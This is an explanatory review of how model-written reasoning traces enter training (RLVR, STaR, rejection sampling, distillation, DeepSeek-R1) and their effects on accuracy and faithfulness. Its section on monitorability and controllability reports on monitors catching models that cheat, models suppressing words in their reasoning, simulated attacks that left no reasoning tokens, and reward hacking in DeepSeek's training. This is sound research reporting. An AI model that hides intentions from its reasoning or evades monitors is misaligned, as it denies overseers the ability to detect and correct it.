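# Training language models on model-generated reasoning text: effects on accuracy, faithfulness and behaviour

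## What reasoning text is and how it gets into training data

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or reasoning text. A trace is one sampled piece of reasoning text together with its answer. Since late 2024, the leading developers have built their strongest models this way. These models produce huge numbers of traces, many of which end in a correct answer, which makes them attractive as training data for the model that wrote them and for other models. But reasoning text is also one of the few places where people can read something about how a model reached its answer, and training on it may change what people can learn from it, so test scores alone can't justify including it in the training data.

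### Two kinds of training

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, such as a common word, a piece of a rare one, a digit or a comma. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on a vast body of existing text so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01.

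Supervised fine-tuning runs the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with a desired response. The model learns to reproduce the response token by token. The procedure doesn't check whether the response is right, so it trains the model to reproduce any mistaken steps along with the correct ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own responses. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this method, in which the model samples responses and a program checks each one, for example against a known solution. A response that passes earns a fixed reward, and the rest earn zero. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its openly released reasoning model, the model writes 16 responses to each question. Each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard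 deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong responses less likely, with further terms that keep each step small.

The checker typically grades only the final answer, but every token in a response receives the same reward (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, 2025). The reasoning tokens are therefore trained along with the answer, even though they weren't graded.

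### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Language models were writing out their steps before reasoning models existed. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, fine-tuned models to write their working in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text adds 9 and 7, notes the carry, then adds the tens. After training on sums of up to eight digits, large enough models with a scratchpad made progress on nine and ten digits, while models trained only on sums and their answers failed completely. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar steps without further training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, though the gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model trained with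 reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of a hard high-school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o.

Training models to reason, rather than only prompting them to, changed the pressures on their reasoning text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a user asks an ordinary chat model to think aloud, the steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In a reasoning model, reinforcement learning shapes the steps mostly according to whether they help produce a rewarded answer. They can therefore contain things that would lose reward in the final answer, such as an intention to cheat. This is why safety researchers care about the text and worry about any training that optimizes how it looks.

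### What a developer can do with a trace

Developers can use reasoning text in training in three ways. They can train a model to reproduce it. They can apply a filter or reward to it, so that its content determines which traces are kept or how high they score. This second use has side effects that need separate discussion. Developers can also keep the text in a training example only as context for the answer.

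DeepSeek combined these uses in training a single model, R1. For helpfulness, the reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored the entire response, including the reasoning. A third reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because an earlier version had switched between English and Chinese.

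The difference between reproducing text and keeping it as context comes down to a loss mask:

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 1 or 0. Where m_t is 1, the token's penalty counts and the model learns to produce that token. Where m_t is 0, the penalty drops out of the sum, but every later token is still conditioned on that token. If m_t is 0 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer, the model learns to answer well given reasoning of that kind, but is not directly trained to write it. Training on the answer may still affect how the model writes reasoning, since the same weights produce both. If the reasoning is deleted instead, the model must learn to produce the answer from the question alone.

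*SPT* (2026), a study of a 360-million-parameter model, uses two common settings of m_t in one pipeline. Mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, uses the plain next-token loss, with m_t equal to 1 for every token. Fine-tuning masks the user's prompt and counts only the assistant's tokens. If the assistant's response contains reasoning text, this mask leaves it in the loss unless the developer zeroes it out separately. Reinforcement learning works in roughly the same way, with the advantage in place of m_t and text the model has just sampled as the training data.

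Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In their illustration, the model answers 27 without steps and 9, the correct answer, with them. Here is an invented trace for that problem and three things a developer might make from it.

| Version | What follows the question in the training example |
|---|---|
| Full trace | They had 23 and used 20, so 3 left. Plus 6 is 9. Wait, does it matter if they bought the 6 first? 23 + 6 = 29, minus 20 is 9. Same. Answer: 9 |
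| Answer only | Answer: 9 |
| Summary plus answer | I subtracted the apples used and added the apples bought. Answer: 9 |
| Rewritten trace | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9 |

All four versions give the same correct answer. The answer-only version trains the model to go from the question to 9 with no written steps. The summary names the method but contains none of the intermediate numbers. Outsiders are likely to end up with the summary when a company hides the raw text. OpenAI, for example, chose to show o1's users a model-written summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

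Text that a model has itself just sampled is on-policy data for that model, and text from any other source is off-policy. The rewritten trace is therefore off-policy for the model in training, even if every line of arithmetic matches the original. It is also shorter, because it drops the moment of doubt, which was a false alarm, and the second check. One can't tell from reading the trace whether those steps were the useful part or padding.

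### The routes into training

Reasoning text reaches a model's training by at least six routes, and DeepSeek's papers document most of them.

A cold start is a first round of fine-tuning on reasoning traces, done before reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes this sequence as common practice. DeepSeek reports using thousands of examples for its own cold start, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a figure above 100,000 and calls the samples on-policy. DeepSeek's count is presumably more reliable. The term "on-policy" also doesn't quite match the textbook's own description, in which R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, produced the samples and a different set of weights was trained on them.

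Rejection sampling means sampling many traces and fine-tuning on those that pass a test. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek gathered about 600,000 reasoning samples for R1 this way, keeping only correct responses, and added some 200,000 samples unrelated to reasoning. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the steps before it are correct. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which a prompted model had correctly answered a school-level word problem, and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence. That rate is low, but the problems were easy, and it could be quite different on hard ones.

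In distillation, one model (the student) trains on text from another (the teacher). DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and published them. According to the same textbook, many models start from chain-of-thought data that developers have taken from existing models, then filtered and polished.

Reinforcement learning can train a model on large amounts of reasoning text without anyone assembling a dataset, which makes this route easy to overlook. R1-Zero trained on 512 responses per step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million traces, several times the number that DeepSeek later selected for fine-tuning. A developer who says that a model was never fine-tuned on reasoning text may still have trained it on a great deal of such text through reinforcement learning.

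The other two routes are through pretraining. A developer can deliberately mix traces into the pretraining or mid-training corpus, where the loss normally covers every token and reasoning is treated like any other prose. Traces can also enter by accident. DeepSeek states that it pretrained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It adds that the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed the base model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. So although R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning, its base model had already seen reasoning traces. DeepSeek credits that exposure with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select. Developers can choose to leave reasoning text out of fine-tuning,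 but keeping it out of a web crawl is much harder, and the amount that gets in is rarely known.

### Faithfulness, monitorability, controllability

Three properties of reasoning text come up whenever someone asks what training has done to it. They are easy to confuse.

Faithfulness is how far the text reflects what led the model to its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing for it by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. If a model copies the answer 9 from a leaked answer key and then writes out 23 − 20 + 6, its reasoning is valid but unfaithful. If it relies on an incorrect subtraction and writes that subtraction down, its reasoning is faithful but invalid.

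*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether it is cheating. Monitorability depends on the monitor, usually another language model, as well as on the model being monitored. Perfectly faithful reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Reasoning text can also be monitorable without being fully faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does long multiplication without ever writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text omits a step that the computation used, but any monitor with the same knowledge can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two rough proxies for monitorability. These are legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, and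 coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needed.

To put a number on monitorability, Guan and colleagues multiply two rates, and call the result g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and clears 95 of the honest ones, so its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every run gets 1 × 0 = 0.

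The more familiar F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.86 for this monitor. If there were 9,900 honest runs instead of 100 and the monitor's error rates were unchanged, F1 would fall to 0.24, while g-mean² would stay at 0.76. Models misbehave at different rates, and a measure meant to compare them shouldn't change for that reason alone. However, the monitor would raise 495 false alarms alongside its 80 catches in the larger set, and g-mean² doesn't reflect this.

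Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text can contain. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a controllability test in which a model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. When the test suite appeared in March 2026, scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models scored below 10%. OpenAI considered this good news for monitoring, since a model that can't avoid a word when asked might also be unable to disguise a plan.

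By October, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* had reported that OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 60.9% on controllability for reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens. Two earlier models had scored far lower on the same test: GPT-5.5 Thinking managed 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. However, a model may be able to control its reasoning without using that ability to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

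### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model puts its reasoning into words. It can't solve some tasks otherwise, and on others it tends to reason in words even though it doesn't have to.

Language models need to write out long reasoning because of their architecture. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It gets back to the early layers only when the model emits a token and reads it on the next pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore run through the written text, which works as the model's memory. Nwadike and colleagues cite a formal version of this argument, in which an idealised Transformer that may write t tokens can simulate any computation of t steps, while a single pass can't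 carry out computations whose depth has to grow with the input.

Wei and colleagues' early experiments fit this account, at least for prompted models. Models prompted to write a row of dots instead of reasoning were about as accurate as they were with no reasoning, so extra tokens alone weren't enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. On one-step problems, where there was little to work out, written reasoning made accuracy slightly better or slightly worse.

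A model that writes out its steps on such easy problems is showing a tendency that comes from training. Different training, such as a length penalty or fine-tuning on answers alone, could make that kind of text unlikely. A monitor that relies on this tendency can catch a good deal, but finding nothing proves little, since the model could have done the same thing without writing anything incriminating. The absence of incriminating text is better evidence when the model needs to write out its reasoning, but it still isn't conclusive. Korbak and colleagues concede that the harmless part of the reasoning might appear in the text while the rest stays inside the network, and that some dangerous acts don't take much reasoning.

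The line between tasks that require written reasoning and tasks that don't can also move. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models compute for longer before each reasoning token, which means they need to write less. Inc. Russia, summarising an OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, says that newer systems more often solve hard tasks without a detailed record of the steps, and lists training methods and cost-cutting among the causes. According to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks in OpenAI's tests of Astra contained no reasoning tokens at all. As fewer tasks require written reasoning, whether a model writes its reasoning down depends more on habit, which is what training data shapes most directly.

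## Training a model on its own reasoning

The most direct way to strengthen a model's tendency to reason in words is to train it on the reasoning it already writes. This requires problems with known answers, but not human-written solutions. The model generates several reasoning traces for each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The developer discards the traces with wrong answers, fine-tunes the model on the rest, and repeats the procedure with the improved model, which should now solve some problems it failed before.

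The model could already produce every trace in the data, so the new information comes from checking the traces against known answers. This check provides a dependable way to tell good traces from bad ones, which the model lacked before training.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) were the first to describe this loop in full, in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples so that it would write out its steps. They generated one trace per problem, choosing the most probable token at each position, and kept the trace if its answer was right. In every round they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the newest collection of traces, because continuing from the previous round's weights risked overfitting. They stopped when accuracy levelled off.

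Without a further step, the loop stalls, because problems the model fails add nothing to the training data. Once the model stops solving new problems, each round trains on much the same set as the last. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with "rationalization". For each failed problem, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model reason towards it. One of their worked examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the reasoning that follows justifies that option. If the model's reasoning ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint. This is an odd thing to train on, because it presents a justification of a known answer as if the model had derived the answer unaided.

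"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" compared a model trained with STaR to the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. The comparison used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
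| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The answer-only model trained on every question in the training set. STaR with rationalization had usable traces for 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and only 28.7% of the GSM8K ones, but still scored higher on both. On CommonsenseQA it nearly matched GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers. The GSM8K scores are very low by current standards and are now mainly of historical interest.

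Rationalization helped much less on GSM8K, where it added traces for only 0.5% of the problems. Its largest effect was on how quickly the model learned addition. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to get good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds with hints, it reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written steps.

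The loop also needs somewhere to start. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get it going with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

### More traces per problem

One trace per problem provides little training data. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 traces per problem in a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then used each model to generate traces for the training problems. A program removed traces with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. They kept one remaining trace for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human solutions, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set.

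For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Of the 100 samples per problem, 53.3 were correct on average, but only 5.25 of those were distinct, even with 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different. Training with the duplicates left in gave similar accuracy but took much longer. So the gain seems to come from having several ways to solve a problem, and extra copies of the same solution add very little. This also explains why extra sampling helps less and less. Three samples per problem already raised accuracy by about two points, but going from 50 samples to 100 raised the number of distinct traces only from 3.94 to 5.25.

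Training the 33-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions did not improve its accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after). On average, it got 88.7 of its 100 samples per problem right, but these contained only 2.78 distinct solutions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the larger model had memorised the human solutions and kept repeating them. A model that already does very well on its training problems can therefore learn little from its own answers to them.

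Pooling reasoning traces from several models improved accuracy. Four models of 7 and 13 billion parameters supplied an average of 12.84 distinct traces per problem, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 49.3% accuracy after training on them. The 33-billion-parameter model reached 57.9% with a slightly larger pool. Most of the text in a pool comes from other models, some of them stronger than the one being trained, so part of the gain comes from distillation.

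### The link to reinforcement learning

Filtering and fine-tuning may look like a cruder alternative to reinforcement learning, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Let π(z|x) be the probability that the model writes trace z for problem x, and let the reward R(z) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward on the problem is

J = Σ_z π(z|x) R(z)

This is the model's pass rate, the share of its samples that are right. To raise it, training follows the gradient of J with respect to the model's weights. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

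∇J = Σ_z π(z|x) R(z) ∇log π(z|x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so a developer can estimate it from a few traces. Methods that do this are called policy-gradient methods. A wrong trace has R = 0 and contributes nothing to the estimate. A right trace contributes ∇log π(z|x), which is also the direction of a supervised fine-tuning step on that trace, because the fine-tuning loss is −log π(z|x) summed over its tokens. Discarding the wrong traces and fine-tuning on the right ones is thus a policy-gradient step, since the filtering has the same effect as multiplying by R.

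Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation and describe STaR as an approximation to it. STaR uses the single most probable trace instead of random samples, and it makes many updates on the same batch. After the first few updates, the model differs from the one that generated the traces, so the estimate becomes less accurate.

Reinforcement learning shortens the interval between rounds of generating traces. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in each round of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 8,192 responses, which DeepSeek used for 16 updates before the slightly changed model wrote a new batch. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, also trains on traces that reach wrong answers.

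That second difference may matter less than one would expect. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models only on correct samples and matched or beat PPO, an older, more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm. It attributes GRPO's main benefit to ignoring problems on which the samples are all right or all wrong. Each reward on such a problem equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't affect the update. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) lists further comparisons in which filtered fine-tuning roughly matched GRPO, but notes that the filtered methods sampled from the current model at every iteration. These results therefore show that discarding wrong traces does little harm to performance, but not that a loop like STaR's, which refreshes its data only once per round, would do as well.

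### The lean towards easy problems

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, n attempts yield at least one correct trace to keep with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 8 attempts, that probability is 0.94 for a problem the model solves 30% of the time and 0.08 for one it solves 1% of the time.

The imbalance is even larger if the developer keeps every correct trace. For example, if half of 1,000 problems have a pass rate of 30% and the other half have a pass rate of 1%, sampling each problem eight times will yield about 1,200 correct traces from the easier half and 40 from the harder half. The harder half would then make up only about 3% of the training data.

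Real datasets show the same bias toward easy problems. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a training set built by rejection sampling from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The hardest level had the most problems in MATH, but over half of them were missing from the sampled set, and the rest accounted for 10.5% of the traces. With enough attempts, the models could solve even hard problems, producing a correct answer to more than 99% of the problems in a test subset of MATH.

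One remedy is to make more attempts at the hard problems. A problem the model solves 1% of the time needs about 284 samples to have the same 0.94 chance of being solved that a 30% problem has with 8. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds attempts in rounds, with say 2 at first, then 10, then 100 for the problems that prove hardest. But not all hard problems are worth the extra attempts. *HS-STaR* (2025) sorted problems by how often the model solved them and trained on each group separately, using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training on only the problems at the edge of the model's ability worked slightly better than training on the full set (by 0.2%), while training on only the easier or only the harder ones worked clearly worse.

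A developer can also cap the number of traces that each problem contributes, which changes what the training optimizes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that rejection sampling followed by a supervised update can follow the gradient of log J, where J is the pass rate on a problem. The ordinary policy gradient follows the gradient of J itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast between maximizing the average pass rate and maximizing the average of its logarithm. The gradient of log J is ∇J divided by J, so a problem with a 1% pass rate has its gradient multiplied by 100 and one with a 30% pass rate by 3.3. However, the developer gets the full multiplier only by sampling until a correct trace turns up. With one kept trace per problem and a limit of 8 attempts, the multiplier can't exceed 8 on average.

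### Right answers from bad reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps traces with bad reasoning. Suppose the question is which of Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn has the shortest day, and a trace gives the answer Jupiter on the grounds that it is the closest of the four to the Sun and that closer planets spin faster. Both claims are false, but Jupiter is the right answer, so the filter keeps the trace and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce both claims.

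A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so 8 samples will include at least one "correct" trace with probability 0.90. Suppose instead that the model reasons soundly to the right option in 30% of its samples and guesses in the rest. Then 47.5% of its traces pass a filter that checks only the final answer, and 37% of those are lucky guesses. If it reasons soundly in only 1% of its samples, 96% of the traces that pass are lucky guesses. The filter is therefore least informative on hard questions, where developers most want extra data, and drawing more samples for those questions mostly adds lucky guesses.

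Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing rationalization with more sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens come up more often. The resulting models were consistently worse. More of the traces reached a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and on addition the written working became meaningless. Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and got good results, but their problems had numerical answers, which are harder to guess, and their filter also checked each calculation.

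DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, about a quarter of its reasoning questions. Each had four to eight options, and the reward depended only on the option the model chose. Science made up a much smaller share of the later fine-tuning set, where science and logic together supplied about 20,500 of 805,000 examples. Most of the rest were mathematics and code.

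Reinforcement learning discourages guessing to some extent, because it penalizes the guesses that fail. In the 30% case, guesses earn an average reward of 0.25 and the group as a whole averages 0.475, so on balance guessing becomes less likely. In the 1% case, the averages are 0.25 and 0.2575, so this effect almost disappears. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) scores the correctness of the reasoning separately from that of the answer, and argues that rewarding only answers still favours sound reasoning. The arithmetic supports this claim where sound reasoning is already fairly common, but supports it much less where sound reasoning is rare.

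One can also filter the traces with correct answers by the quality of their steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that this worked better than filtering on answers alone, though filtering on the reasoning also affects what the model learns to write. A model may still write valid steps without using them to reach its answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a model's predictions depended on earlier text in ways that its stated steps didn't account for. They found that this had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was correct, so selecting for correct answers is an unreliable way to select for faithful reasoning.

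### DeepSeek-R1's pipeline

DeepSeek-R1 combines all these pieces, and other developers have treated it as a template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the clearest documentation of a recipe for training a reasoning model and says Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models mirror it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the de facto reference implementation.

To start the pipeline, DeepSeek gathered thousands of problems, sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero, and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this set, which was the cold start. The first round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and staying in one language. DeepSeek sampled new traces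 from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, leaving out any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. These traces became the 600,000 reasoning examples in the next fine-tuning set. The final round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. It used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400, because DeepSeek found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

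DeepSeek published scores for each stage on benchmarks including AIME, a math competition exam; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary requests.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
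| R1-Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on sampled traces and other data | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The finished model is far better than R1-Zero at ordinary requests but barely better on AIME. It is worse on GPQA and on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, where it scored 78.8 to R1-Zero's 88.1. Much of this pipeline would be hard to justify if the aim had been to get the highest scores in mathematics and science.

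*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the cold start partly as a way to keep training stable, claiming that reinforcement learning without it produces mixed languages and repetitive loops. R1-Zero did mix languages, but it also reached 77.9% on AIME, so its training can hardly have been a failure. DeepSeek describes its own motivation for the cold start as "primarily product-driven". Users like reasoning that reads as a first-person train of thought, so the annotators wrote it that way, and "I" appears more often in R1's reasoning than in R1-Zero's. DeepSeek warns that users may trust this style more than they should, since it reflects choices made by the company's engineers. People chose the tone of R1's reasoning before the large-scale training began, which matters to anyone who reads it for signs of what the model is doing.

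### New abilities or greater reliability

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Researchers still disagree about how to explain such gains. The base model may already have been able to solve most of these problems occasionally, with training making it reliable, or training may have produced solutions that the base model would never have written.

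Much of the argument relies on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If the base model, given 256 attempts, can solve every problem the trained model can, then training has mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier study, known as Limit-of-RLVR, found roughly this. Standard reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k unchanged, and sometimes lowered it, because the trained model's samples are less varied.

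*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, with an average pass rate of 23.5%. The result is clear, but it covers a small model and a few easy problems. The paper also finds that short training mostly teaches the model to format its answers properly, and that longer training also modestly improves its reasoning.

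*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that sharpening the base model's own preferences, so that likely traces become even likelier, didn't consistently recover training's gain on AIME. Sharpening might have been enough if training only made a model more reliable. Another intervention did much better. The researchers let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. So the trained model's advantage seems to lie in a small share of decisions, which the base model wouldn't have made by following its own preferences more strictly. In a trace of 5,000 tokens, though, 4% is still 200 substitutions.

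*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can chain them into solutions that the base model lacked. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model that gets each step right half the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling would find a correct trace. If training on shorter problems raised its success rate per step to 90%, it would solve the 20-step problem about 12% of the time.

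In STaR's addition experiment, GPT-J's accuracy on longer sums started close to zero, and without hints it rose one digit length at a time. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit problems, although it had never trained on sums of those lengths.

This route requires easier problems that share steps with the hard ones. A problem on which every sample fails contributes nothing by itself, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also stresses. The paper sorts problems by whether the model can solve them, solves them only after many attempts, or never solves them, and argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could solve. That claim is compatible with Limit-of-RLVR's result, which concerned standard training. On mathematics benchmarks,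 most of the gain from the usual recipe looks better described as greater reliability than as new abilities. The case for new abilities is strongest where researchers control the mix of problems, as they do in synthetic tasks and curricula.

Pass@k also overstates the base model's reasoning ability because, like an answer filter, it accepts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Some of the problems that a base model "could already solve" at large k may therefore be ones it never solved by reasoning.

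## Training on another model's reasoning: what the student gains

In distillation, the student gets new information from the teacher, whereas a model training on its own traces gets it from checking the answers. The teacher is usually a stronger model, so the student can learn from solutions it would rarely or never have found by itself.

The loss shows what this demands of the student. Let π_T(z|x) be the probability that the teacher writes trace z for problem x, and π_S(z|x) the student's probability for the same trace. Averaged over the teacher's traces, the fine-tuning loss is

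−Σ_z π_T(z|x) log π_S(z|x) = H(π_T) + KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

The first term, H(π_T), is the entropy of the teacher's traces, a measure of how varied they are. Training the student doesn't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the student writes exactly as the teacher does. It becomes large when the student gives a very low probability to text the teacher often writes. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the student towards all of the teacher's habits, including ones the student can't use well.

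### Distilled students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six openly available models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the results show what imitation alone can achieve. LiveCodeBench, in the last column, is a set of programming problems.

| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
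| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps, without any traces from R1. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled model of the same size. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the student already finds occasionally, while R1's traces supplied better ones. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, so it favours distillation only for a developer who already has a strong teacher. It is also weak evidence about the effect of the reasoning text itself, since DeepSeek reported no matching student trained on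 R1's answers alone.

A small fraction of that data can produce much of the gain. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces and raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Its LiveCodeBench score rose less, from 48.9% to 57.0%. They got similar results with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Earlier work had found that LoRA teaches models new facts poorly, so Li and colleagues suggest that the student mostly learns a pattern of reasoning rather than new knowledge.

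The students also kept abilities that one of their teachers lacked. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 42.5% on a test of following instructions. A student trained on 17,000 of QwQ's traces scored 75.8%, close to the 78.7% it scored before training. Its score on school mathematics in several languages fell more, from 42.3% to 33.0%.

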